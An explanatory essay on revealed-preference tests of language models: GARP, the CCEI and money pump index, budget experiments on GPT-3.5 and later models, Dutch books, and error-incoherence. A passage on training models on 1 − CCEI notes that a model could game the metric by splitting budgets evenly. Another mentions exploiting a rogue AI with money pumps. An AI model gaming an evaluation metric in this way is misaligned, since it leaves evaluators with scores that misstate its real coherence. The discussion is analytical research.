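Suppose a chooser has $10 a day to spend on coffee and tea. On Monday a coffee costs $2 and a tea $1, and the chooser buys four coffees and two teas. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and the chooser buys two coffees and four teas.

On Monday, the chooser could have bought Tuesday's bundle for $8 and had $2 left over. Buying Monday's bundle instead reveals a strict preference for it. But Monday's bundle would also have cost $8 on Tuesday, so Tuesday's purchase reveals the opposite preference.

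In general, let pᵢ be the prices in decision i and xᵢ the bundle chosen, so that pᵢ·xⱼ is the cost of bundle j at those prices. The choice reveals a preference for xᵢ over xⱼ if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ pᵢ·xᵢ, and a strict preference if xⱼ costs less. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, requires that no chain of revealed preferences returns to its starting bundle if any link is strict. The coffee and tea purchases violate GARP with a chain of two links.

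The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that budget choices satisfy GARP if and only if some continuous, increasing and concave utility function would produce them. (Concave means, roughly, that extra amounts add less and less.) An equivalent condition is that we can find a utility uᵢ for each bundle and a positive number λᵢ for each decision, roughly the value of an extra dollar, such that

uⱼ − uᵢ ≤ λᵢ (pᵢ·xⱼ − pᵢ·xᵢ) for every pair of decisions.

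For coffee and tea, Tuesday's utility minus Monday's must be at most −2λ₁, and Monday's minus Tuesday's must be at most −2λ₂. Adding these inequalities gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when λ₁ and λ₂ are positive.

The word "increasing" excludes the trivial function that values every bundle equally and so fits any purchases at all.

### Three ways to score a violation

GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so economists use indices to measure how badly a set of choices fails it. The critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) measures how far the budgets must shrink before the violation disappears. For a number e between 0 and 1, we count xᵢ as revealed preferred to xⱼ only if pᵢ·xⱼ ≤ e(pᵢ·xᵢ), and the CCEI is the largest e at which GARP holds. Suppose someone has $10 on each of two days, and each day rejects an $8 bundle that they choose on the other day. At e = 0.9, each day's budget counts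 as $9, and the rejected bundle still costs less than that. At e = 0.8, it costs exactly the reduced budget, so neither preference is strict, GARP holds, and the CCEI is 0.8.

*Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) defines the Houtman–Maks index as the number of decisions that must be discarded before the rest satisfy GARP. Here its value is one, which leaves one of the two decisions. The index does not depend on the size of a violation.

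The money pump index measures how much a trader could in principle extract from a cycle, as a share of what the chooser spent in it. Kader (2026), in *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index*, gives the formula

MPI = Σ (pᵢ·xᵢ − pᵢ·xᵢ₊₁) / Σ pᵢ·xᵢ,

where each decision's bundle is compared with the next one in the cycle. For coffee and tea this is (2 + 2)/20 = 0.2. The chooser paid $20 for two bundles that would have cost $16 if it had bought each on the other day. This is a calculation from purchases, and it doesn't show that the chooser would accept a series of losing trades.

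When there are many cycles, researchers usually take the mean or median of the cycles' money pump indices. But 25 decisions allow more than a trillion possible cycles of length ten alone, so Kader estimates the average by sampling.

Chen, Lanier and Quah prove that no index can both change smoothly with the data and give a perfect score only when GARP holds. Suppose the chooser has $12 a day at the same prices, and buys four coffees and four teas on Monday and two coffees and five teas on Tuesday. Tuesday's bundle would have cost $9 on Monday, and Monday's would have cost exactly $12 on Tuesday. These choices violate GARP, but the CCEI is 1, a perfect score, because the slightest cut to Tuesday's budget removes the violation. The Houtman–Maks index counts the one decision that must be discarded to satisfy GARP, but it would have dropped to zero if the chooser had bought slightly more tea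 and less coffee on Monday, because GARP would then have held.

### GPT-3.5 and the wording of prices

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave budget tasks to GPT-3.5-Turbo. In each of 25 decisions, the model divided 100 points between two goods at randomly drawn prices. The tasks covered four domains, each with its own pair of goods: two risky assets; money today and money in a month; money for the model and money for a stranger; and meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each domain 100 times and recruited 347 people in the United States for comparison. Economists call this method revealed preference analysis, but GPT-3.5's answers were stated preferences because it never received the goods.

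| Average CCEI | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, original format | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT-3.5, original format | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT-3.5, prices reworded | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT-3.5, menu of 11 bundles | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

In the original format, 81 to 95 of every 100 runs satisfied GARP exactly. The researchers then changed the price information from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", without changing any budget. In the social domain, GPT-3.5 then tended to buy relatively more of a good when its relative price was higher, as our coffee and tea buyer did. Scores also fell when the model had to choose from a menu of bundles instead of naming its own amounts. The same changes lowered people's scores too, but by less.

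So the same model looked more rational than people or much less rational, depending on how the question was asked. The high scores in the original format are valid evidence of how GPT-3.5 handled that format, but they can't support a general claim about its preferences.

### What changed in later models

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, repeated the risk and social tasks with four later models. In their standard condition, each model made its 25 decisions one at a time, with the earlier ones still in view. They also tried putting all 25 decisions in one prompt, and replacing free amounts with a menu of 21 options. The table gives the average CCEI for risk, then for social choices:

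| Model | One at a time | All in one prompt | Menus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, 0.994 | 0.999, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.000, 0.999 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.953, 0.968 | 0.841, 0.756 | 0.853, 0.936 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.980, 0.994 | 0.739, 0.889 | 0.902, 0.916 |

The two large models no longer had trouble with menus, but the two small ones still did. This fits the view that coherence improves with capability, though four models from four developers are weak evidence of a trend. The study did not test the reworded prices, so it is unclear whether later models have overcome that weakness. It also did not test putting each decision in a new conversation. A model that can see its earlier answers, or that writes all 25 together, may be consistent partly because it copies its own pattern.

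The best models also score too close together to be ranked. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both averaged 1.000 on risk, and a gap between 0.994 and 0.999 has little practical meaning even if statistically significant.

The newest of these four models dates from March 2025, but more recent models have taken other economic tests. The LessWrong post *LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* describes an experiment that made 25,920 calls to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models frequently chose the safer of two gambles but put a higher value on the riskier one, and their separate judgments often disagreed even at the highest reasoning settings. A budget test can't detect this kind of reversal because all its questions have the same form.

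### Simple rules that get a perfect score

A chooser that always spends half its budget on each good satisfies GARP at any prices, because it maximizes an ordinary utility function, the quantity of one good times the quantity of the other. For example, if coffee costs $2 and tea costs $1 on Monday, and the prices swap on Tuesday, a chooser with $10 each day buys 2.5 coffees and 5 teas on Monday, then 5 coffees and 2.5 teas on Tuesday. Each day, the other day's bundle would have cost $12.50, which is over budget.

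Spending everything on the good listed first also satisfies GARP, as long as the order of the goods stays the same. A model with a bias toward the first option can therefore have a CCEI of 1 in a budget experiment, even though the same bias produces preference cycles when researchers randomize the order.

Chen, Liu and colleagues ruled out that habit for GPT-3.5 in the original format by checking that it bought relatively less of a good when its relative price rose. However, the utility functions they fitted suggest another simple rule. The functions had the form

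U = [αx^ρ + (1 − α)y^ρ]^(1/ρ),

or an equivalent one, where α is the weight on one of the two amounts and ρ describes how readily the chooser gives up one for the other. For GPT-3.5, α was between 0.50 and 0.51 and ρ between 0.47 and 0.52 in all four domains. People's values varied much more, with α between 0.51 and 0.74 and ρ between 0.33 and 0.98.

If α and ρ are both exactly ½, the best choice is to divide the points in proportion to the exchange rates. For example, if a point buys one unit of tea or half a unit of coffee, two-thirds of the points should go to tea. GPT-3.5 may therefore have used this same rule for its choices about food, assets, payment dates and sharing with strangers. We can't confirm this from the fitted values, but it would be odd for four unrelated sets of preferences to produce such similar values.

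Chen, Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 resorted to splitting its points evenly when prices were worded in an unfamiliar way. That can't fully explain its low scores, because a model that always split its points evenly would have scored 1. GPT-3.5 must have departed from this rule or mixed it with others.

Satisfying GARP doesn't require reasoning. *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods* reports that worms choose as if maximizing utility, and notes that such consistency neither requires nor proves logical thought.

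Economists have stricter tests for choices under uncertainty. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) extends the CCEI to measure how far choices depart from expected utility, or from the weaker requirement of never taking a portfolio when the same money would buy better chances of high payoffs. A model that always put all its money into the first of two assets that were equally likely to pay off, even when the first was more expensive, would satisfy GARP but fail this requirement.

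### How easily could a random chooser pass?

Two choices can violate GARP only if their budget lines cross. If every price rises and the budget stays at $10, the bundle chosen earlier is no longer affordable, so no pair of choices can form a cycle.

Even the coffee and tea budgets, which do cross, are a weak test. The chooser violates GARP only by spending more than two-thirds of the money on whichever drink is more expensive, on both days. Someone who picks a random point on each budget line passes 89% of the time.

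In 1987, the economist Stephen Bronars proposed checking an experiment's power by simulating such random choosers. On the 25 budgets that Chen, Liu and colleagues used, 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP, so GPT-3.5's high scores aren't explained by budgets that make GARP easy to satisfy. But random choosers can violate GARP and still have a CCEI well above zero. In *Experimental evidence of physician social preferences*, a study of how doctors divide money with others, 25,000 simulated random choosers averaged 0.60. GPT-3.5's 0.698 for social choices with reworded prices may therefore be close to random behavior, although the two experiments used different budgets.

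*The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (Crawford and Tian, 2026) proves that, under mild conditions on prices and for a fixed number of decisions, the share of random choosers who satisfy GARP approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of goods grows. In an example with two decisions, 82% pass with two goods and 95% with three.

Random choosers are more likely to pass GARP when there are more goods. A violation requires a cycle, and a cycle needs at least one bundle to be concentrated on goods that are cheap at another decision's prices. When a random chooser spreads money over many goods, the cheap and expensive ones tend to average out. In a simulation of a standard design with 25 decisions and 20 goods, 60% of random choosers passed. Adding decisions lowers the pass rate, but only slowly. An AI agent that shopped for a household could therefore satisfy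 GARP almost whatever it bought, unless it made a very large number of purchases.

### What does a CCEI of 0.8 mean?

Researchers often take a critical cost efficiency index of 0.8 to mean that the chooser wasted 20% of its money, and Dembo and colleagues still describe the index in similar terms. In *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, Echenique (2022) objects that waste means the chooser could have had the same benefit for less, and that no utility function fits the choices well enough to say what the benefit was.

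The interpretation happens to work for coffee and tea, because buying each bundle on the other day would have saved 20%. Echenique gives an example with two purchases of $1 each, where one of the rejected bundles would have cost 80 cents and the other 50. The CCEI is again 0.8, because cutting the budgets by 20% is enough to break the weaker link in the cycle. But swapping the purchases would have saved 35%, which is also the money pump index. A CCEI of 0.8 does establish that some utility function ranks each chosen bundle at least as high as anything costing less than 80% of that decision's budget.

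The CCEI can also miss large differences in consistency. Echenique imagines two consumers, Alice and Bob, who each have two conflicting sets of preferences. Alice uses one set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates between the two. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. The Houtman–Maks index distinguishes them, because satisfying GARP requires discarding only one of Alice's decisions but five of Bob's. In another of Echenique's examples, the consumer whose preferences change more has the higher CCEI.

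A language model that misread a single question out of 25 could likewise score no better than one that reversed its preferences in every other answer, because the CCEI counts only the most severe violation. This dependence on one answer may also make the CCEI unreliable. In *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*, people's CCEI scores on two sets of budget choices had a correlation of −0.03. The correlation for the Houtman–Maks index was higher, at 0.30, but still poor. Unreliability is a less serious problem for models, since researchers can run one a hundred times and average the scores.

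### Training a model to satisfy GARP

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using these indices both to evaluate language models and to train them. The advantage is that nobody has to supply correct answers. A program generates budget problems, the model answers them, and the program computes 1 − CCEI. Developers can report this number or add it to the training loss. Because Afriat's theorem works in both directions, a model whose answers satisfy GARP has passed every test of utility maximization that those answers could provide. Andrews describes similar penalties for stated probabilities, based on Dutch books, and for choices that combine beliefs with utilities. The paper contains no experiments.

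Some of the problems above have partial solutions. The CCEI can be 1 despite a violation when there are exact ties, but drawing prices at random makes such ties almost impossible. Describing each choice problem in several ways and scoring all the answers together would penalize a model whose choices depended on the wording. Andrews also recommends giving the model a fixed role within each batch of questions. Whether roles matter is uncertain. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Wen in which expert roles substantially reduced GARP compliance, but Wang, Yao and colleagues found that assigned personas had no significant effect on the CCEI.

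Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, doubt that the penalty would work well because it could affect training in unexpected ways, someone would have to choose its weight, and the CCEI is too sensitive to experimental design to be a good target. They instead trained Chronos-2, Amazon's forecasting model, on the purchases of 40,000 simulated consumers who all satisfied GARP. This reduced its errors in predicting the choices of 154 real people by 31% for the next choice and 17–18% over longer periods, even though only 20 of those people satisfied GARP. The result is good evidence that GARP is useful for predicting consumers, but it doesn't show that such training would make a language model's own choices more coherent.

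Training on 1 − CCEI would probably also make the CCEI a worse measure. A model could reduce the penalty to zero by learning to spend half of every budget on each good, while its answers to other questions remained as inconsistent as before. Andrews suggests that a second model could search for problems that expose violations, but it would find none here, because an even split satisfies GARP at all prices. Rewording the problems wouldn't help either if the model split the money evenly under every wording.

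Andrews intends the penalties to supplement other training and accepts that coherence is not enough for good behavior, because a model can satisfy every axiom while pursuing a terrible objective. Some evidence suggests that coherence can also improve when a model isn't trained for it directly. Andrews cites Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model to forecast real events and found that its probabilities became less open to exploitation. A consistency score remains informative in such a case because the model was not trained to satisfy that test.

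Developers who did train on budget problems could keep some of this advantage by measuring coherence with a different task, such as checking whether the model now puts the higher price on whichever of two gambles it chose. If it still priced the other one higher, the training would have taught it little beyond dividing budgets consistently.

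## Can an inconsistent model be exploited?

Some models choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one, and a trader could in principle profit from this. Suppose a model values the safe gamble at $4 and the risky one at $5. The trader sells it the risky gamble for $5, swaps that for the safe gamble, which the model prefers, and buys the safe gamble back for $4. The model now holds nothing and has lost $1. Researchers usually calculate this loss from a model's answers without offering it any trades, so the calculation doesn't show whether the model would actually make them.

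### A money pump, step by step

Take again the agent that prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. It starts with a ticket to Amsterdam and $100, and a trader charges $5 for each swap:

| Offer | Ticket afterward | Money afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Swap Amsterdam for Bangkok | Bangkok | $95 |
| Swap Bangkok for Cardiff | Cardiff | $90 |
| Swap Cardiff for Amsterdam | Amsterdam | $85 |

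The agent has its original ticket and $15 less, and the trader can start again. The pump depends on four assumptions about the agent:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Each preference is strict and worth more than $5 | The agent refuses to pay, though a smaller fee might still work |
| The agent trades whenever it prefers what is on offer | It may name Cardiff as the better trip but keep the ticket it has |
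| It has no foresight and judges each offer alone | It sees where the trades lead and stops early |
| It has no memory of earlier trades, or ignores it | At the third offer, it notices that it once had the Amsterdam ticket for nothing |

Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments as proof that cyclic preferences are irrational, doesn't find this version convincing. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can reason backward. It would accept the third swap, so accepting the second would leave it with the Amsterdam ticket and $15 less. It prefers Bangkok to that, so it pays $5 for Bangkok, refuses Cardiff, and ends with a ticket it prefers to the one it started with.

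*Money-Pump Arguments* answers with a different set of offers, in which foresight causes the loss. The agent again starts with Amsterdam and knows everything in advance. The trader makes these offers in order, and stops as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay $5 and keep the Amsterdam ticket.
2. Swap Amsterdam for Cardiff, free of charge.
3. Swap Amsterdam for Bangkok, free of charge.

An agent that refused all three offers would keep its ticket and its money. But this agent prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, so it would accept the third offer. The second offer is therefore a choice between Cardiff and Bangkok, and the agent would take Cardiff. The first offer is then a choice between Cardiff and Amsterdam with $5 less. The agent prefers Amsterdam, so it pays $5 for a ticket it already had. Gustafsson describes a longer version in which the agent pays more than $1 million.

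The agent could still avoid exploitation by resolving at the start to refuse everything and sticking to that plan. Gustafsson excludes this by assuming that only the options still ahead should affect a choice, and argues that agents that stick to their plans have problems of their own. His assumption may be right about rationality, but it is a weaker basis for predicting what a machine will do, since a developer could build an agent that sticks to its plans.

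### Dutch books

A Dutch book exploits inconsistent probabilities instead of inconsistent preferences. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of rain in Cardiff tomorrow and, in answer to a separate question, a 50% chance of no rain. If the model is willing to bet at those odds, a bookmaker can charge it $60 for a bet that pays $100 if it rains and $50 for a bet that pays $100 if it doesn't. The model has paid $110 and will get back $100 whatever the weather. If the two probabilities added up to less than 100%, the bookmaker would buy the bets from the model instead.

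The argument goes back to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. Bruno de Finetti later proved that someone can make a Dutch book against a finite set of stated probabilities exactly when no probability distribution fits them. Andrews uses this theorem to design penalties for language models. The theorem assumes that the agent will buy or sell bets at the prices it states and will accept any combination of them.

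The exploiter also needs to succeed without inside information, because even a coherent agent can lose bets to someone who knows more. The philosopher Rabinowicz describes both money pumps and Dutch books as the work of a clever bookie who knows no more than the agent.

### Do agents have to maximize expected utility to avoid losses?

Many writers on AI safety have argued that sufficiently advanced agents will maximize expected utility, because agents that don't will sometimes pursue dominated strategies, and sufficiently advanced agents won't pursue them. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem supports the first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't mention dominated strategies, and Dutch book arguments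 constrain an agent's probabilities but not its preferences. The complete class theorem connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximizing expected utility, but only for agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive.

A money pump against preferential gaps would help repair the argument. Suppose an agent prefers Bangkok with a free breakfast to Bangkok without one, but has a preferential gap between Cardiff and either version of Bangkok. It might swap Bangkok with breakfast for Cardiff, then swap Cardiff for Bangkok without breakfast, and end up with a worse option than it started with.

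Thornley replies that the agent's preferences don't force it to make both swaps. It can follow a rule of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up the breakfast, it refuses plain Bangkok and keeps Cardiff. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred plain Bangkok to Cardiff. Thornley shows that the rule works in general if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows the offers in advance, and it can reason backward. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences.

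The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that the missing theorem is easy to supply. He argued that a trader can charge an agent a penny for each step of a cycle, and that where the agent has no preference between two options, the trader can swap either for the other as needed because the agent has no reason to object. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that prefers not to lose money does have a reason to object.

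Yudkowsky also asked for an example of behavior that is incoherent without being dominated, which is harder to give. An agent with a gap in its preferences that takes Cardiff and then refuses plain Bangkok behaves just like one that values Cardiff and Bangkok with breakfast equally. If both started again with Cardiff and no history, the agent with the gap might accept plain Bangkok, but the other would not. One commenter argued that an agent with gaps and a memory will generally look, from outside, as if it had complete preferences. Thornley replied to a similar objection that agents with many gaps may behave quite differently from expected-utility maximizers.

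A further reply shows how much Thornley's defense depends on foresight. Suppose an agent prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, but has a preferential gap between Cardiff and Amsterdam. Offered Cardiff or Amsterdam, it might take Amsterdam, then pay a penny to swap Amsterdam for Bangkok and another to swap Bangkok for Cardiff, which it could have had for free at the start. The rule about rejected options would prevent this only by making the agent refuse Bangkok, which it prefers to Amsterdam. Thornley answered that an agent that foresaw the later trades would take Cardiff immediately.

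Thornley accepted a commenter's summary that, to avoid dominated strategies, an agent needs either complete preferences or all three of foresight, knowledge of the offers and the right rule. A language model that answers each offer in a new conversation couldn't apply the rule even if it had learned it, because it has no record of what it turned down.

### Are next-word predictors bound to be exploitable?

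Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models are exploitable because of the way they work. A person who is unsure which of several forecasts is right can average them. A next-word predictor instead gives the answer most likely to follow the question, or picks one at random according to those likelihoods. Suppose a model divides its probability among three forecasts of a soccer match:

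| Forecast | Probability the model gives it | Home win | Draw | Home win or draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

The most likely answers are 30% for a home win and 40% for a draw, both from the first forecast. The most likely answer for "home win or draw" is also 30%, because the other two forecasts both give that number and together outweigh the first. A bookmaker can therefore sell the model a bet that pays $100 on a home win for $30 and one that pays $100 on a draw for $40, then buy from it a bet that pays $100 on "home win or draw" for $30. The model loses $40 whatever the result. A person who averaged the forecasts would answer 21%, 25% and 46%, which are consistent.

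The same problem can affect preferences, because a mixture of consistent rankings can produce a cycle. In Goldstein's example, the model spreads its probability over four rankings of three options. If it always gives the more likely answer, it chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, with each choice favored by 60% to 40%.

These examples work only if the model's probability is spread over several rankings. If a single ranking had more than half of the probability, the more likely answer would always follow that ranking and there would be no cycle. Goldstein expects the probability to stay spread out because models learn from varied text and training penalizes extreme predictions. Goldstein considers later training, such as training on human feedback, irrelevant to the argument.

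Trained assistants fit this picture poorly. In experiments by Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o gave the same answer about 90% of the time and had a cycle rate of about 2.5%. Cycles also don't seem to be most common in the models closest to pure next-word prediction. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) tested ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3 and found that they generally satisfied transitivity. All the violations were in versions trained to chat or follow instructions. However, the test compared the choices with statistical models of transitive preference, so a Llama version could pass and still produce an occasional cycle.

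Occasional cycles may be enough for Goldstein's argument, since a model that can be exploited only rarely is still not ideally rational. When a model's answers are random, even a firm preference between two options doesn't fully protect it. Suppose a model with a Cardiff ticket refuses to pay for a swap to Amsterdam 99% of the time. A trader who repeats the offer in new conversations will succeed after about 100 attempts on average, and can then charge the model to swap back. If the model keeps no records, a low cycle rate slows the trader's profits but doesn't rule out a loss for the model.

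Goldstein concedes that a model may escape exploitation within a single conversation. A capable model that can see its earlier answers of 30% for a home win and 40% for a draw can be nearly certain that its answer for "a home win or a draw" should be 70%. This undermines Goldstein's suggestion that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a rogue AI. The plan would work only if the AI made each trade without checking a record of the others, which seems unlikely for a system that managed large amounts of money.

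### Losses calculated from a model's answers

Andrews cites *Dutch Books and Money Pumps*, a 2025 conference paper by Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper, as finding that language models' incoherent probabilities and intransitive preferences can be directly exploited. Chadwick and colleagues constructed Dutch books and money pumps against the models and proposed correcting the models' outputs afterward. Andrews doesn't give the size of the losses or say whether the models made the trades themselves, so the citation supports only the claim that a trader could exploit the models' answers.

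In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measured the largest profit that a bookmaker could guarantee. They gave 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns, without naming the company, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. The questions covered 14 events, formed by combining four ranges in every possible way. They asked each question in a separate session and repeated the procedure for 100 combinations of stock and date.

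A computer then searched for the best set of bets. Let pᵢ be the model's probability for event i and bᵢ the bookmaker's stake on it, which is negative for a bet against the event. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The guaranteed profit is

max over b of [ min over j of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The minimum is the bookmaker's profit in the worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest such profit that any choice of bets can guarantee. Limiting the total stake to $1 keeps the profit finite. In the rain example, a stake of 50 cents against each event guarantees a profit of 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.5 − 1) = 0.05 dollars, or 5 cents. The same number, 0.05, is how far the probabilities are from being coherent, since lowering each by five percentage points gives 55% and 45%, which add up to 100%.

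The average profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents against GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. Rounding could account for at most 0.005 cents of this profit. Models with more coherent forecasts also tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was more coherent than much newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings, so differences in how much the models reasoned may explain part of this ranking.

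Some of the incoherence may come from counting errors. In one of its worst cases, GPT-OSS-120B gave probabilities of 40.00% and 38.33% to two neighboring ranges, but 81.67% to the two combined instead of 78.33%. Its three answers equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, so the model had probably tried to count how many of the 60 past returns fell in each range, and miscounted. When the researchers included the counts for the four ranges in the prompt, the average profit fell.

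Goldstein's explanation doesn't fit this model well. The model was rarely undecided between several forecasts, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five repetitions, yet its forecasts were still inconsistent with each other. Averaging the five answers helped only a little because they rarely differed.

The profit depended much more on how the researchers asked. When they put all 14 events in one query, it fell almost to the level expected from rounding, which supports Goldstein's concession about single conversations. Irrelevant remarks from the user could raise it about tenfold. An expression of optimism about the stock and an admittedly uninformed guess of 70% were among the most damaging. Adding events that involved two stocks, such as "stock A falls in the lowest range and stock B in the highest", increased the profit by 0.24 cents on average, compared with asking about each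 stock separately.

No model placed a bet in this experiment. Andrews and Sarkar calculated the profits from separate answers, assuming that a model would trade at exactly the probability it stated. If GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, charged half a cent more per dollar staked when selling a bet and paid half a cent less when buying one, the guaranteed profit would disappear for 85 of the 100 combinations of stock and date. The same margin would hardly protect Mistral Small 3.2, so a betting site that used that model to set odds one question at a time could lose a lot of money.

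Cycle rates, like the money pump index, come from choices made without a trader, so they can't show whether a model would pay the fees or detect that it was trading in a circle.

### Testing a model with real trades

To test whether an inconsistent model can be exploited, researchers would have to let it trade. The goods could be tasks, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, and the model would have to do whichever task it held at the end. The currency should be something that helps with the task, such as a limited number of web searches, because a model that has no use for the currency loses nothing by its own standards when it pays a fee.

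The researchers would first ask the model to choose between pairs of tasks, in separate conversations and in both orders, to find some triples where its choices form a cycle and others where they don't. A program would then offer the trades one after another in a single new conversation. It would keep a ledger, show the model its current task and remaining searches before each offer, and let it refuse without penalty. The researchers should vary the fee, because a model that is indifferent between the tasks could also trade in a circle when swaps are free. They should also fix the number of offers in advance, because a program that keeps offering trades could eventually exploit almost any model that sometimes answers at random.

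A model that accepted every offer would lose all its searches even if its preferences were consistent. To detect this, some offers should be obviously bad, such as giving up a search to exchange a task for an identical one. Giving up searches for a task the model prefers isn't a loss, so the researchers should count a loss only when the model ends up with a task it held earlier and fewer searches than it had then.

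The test also needs a control agent, a program with one fixed ranking and about as much randomness as the model. Suppose the control follows its ranking in 90% of its choices and starts with its least preferred task. The probability that it accepts two upgrades and then mistakenly pays to return to the first task is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 8%. An equally reliable agent with cyclic preferences would complete the same cycle with probability 0.9³, or about 73%. If the model completes the cycle about as often as the control, its losses are probably random mistakes.

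Repeating the test with the ledger and earlier trades hidden would measure how much the model's memory protects it. To test foresight, the researchers could announce all the offers in advance and use Gustafsson's version, where the agent can pay at the start to keep what it has, because only an agent that reasons backward will make that payment. They would also need to disguise the trades, because money pumps are a standard example in writing about decision theory and a model that refuses the third swap may just have recognized the puzzle.

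## How much of a model's error is random?

A control agent helps to separate losses caused by a cyclic ranking from losses caused by random mistakes. Hägele and colleagues made a similar distinction for wrong answers. A model may give the same wrong answer to a question every time, or its answer may change from run to run. Their measure, error-incoherence, is the share of a model's total error that comes from variance between runs.

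### Bias and variance

Suppose a multiple-choice question asks for the capital of Wales. Over many runs, a model answers Cardiff 60% of the time, Swansea 30%, Newport 10% and Wrexham never. We can write each answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen city and 0 for the others. The correct answer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the model's average answer is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0).

The squared bias is the squared distance from the average answer to the correct one, 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.26. The variance is the average squared distance from the individual answers to the average answer, or 0.54. They sum to 0.80, the average squared distance from the individual answers to the correct one. The model's error-incoherence on this question is 0.54/0.80, or about 0.68. A model that always answered Swansea would have no variance and an error-incoherence of 0.

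For a whole test, the researchers add up each part over all the questions:

error-incoherence = Σ variance / Σ (bias² + variance).

The score describes what the error consists of and ignores how large it is. Take two models:

| Model | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Large | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

The large model has lower bias and lower variance, and its total error is a quarter of the smaller model's. Its score is higher only because its bias fell more than its variance.

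When an outcome is either pass or fail, this effect follows from the formula. If a model passes a test with probability p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). These add up to 1 − p, so the error-incoherence on that test is p, the pass rate. If a model's pass rate improves from 10% to 90%, its error-incoherence rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used a measure that behaves quite differently. Their outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², averaged over tasks, and it counts reliable success as well as reliable failure:

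| Pass rate on one task | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The middle column is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to rely on an agent. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Their overall reliability score also includes robustness and well-judged confidence.

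Error-incoherence depends on how a model's failures are spread across many tests. A model that always passes half of the tests and always fails the other half scores 0. A model that fails equally often overall, but passes each test half of the time, scores 0.5.

### The Kullback–Leibler version

Most of the main results use a second version of the measure, for models that give a probability to each option. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

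D(p‖q) = Σ p(c) ln[p(c)/q(c)],

which is zero when the distributions p and q are the same and grows as they move apart. The decomposition is

E[−ln f(correct)] = D(y‖f̄) + E[D(f̄‖f)].

Here f is the model's probability distribution over the options in one run, E averages over runs, and y is the distribution that puts all the probability on the correct option. The left side is the average penalty for giving the correct option too little probability. The first term on the right is the bias and the second is the variance.

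The central answer f̄ is a geometric mean, which we find by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities, converting back, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. *Understanding the bias-variance tradeoff of Bregman divergences* (2022) explains that each Bregman divergence determines the space in which to average, which for this loss function is the space of logarithms. *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks* (2020) applied the same decomposition to networks trained on different parts of a dataset. The Hot Mess experiments keep the network fixed and vary only the run.

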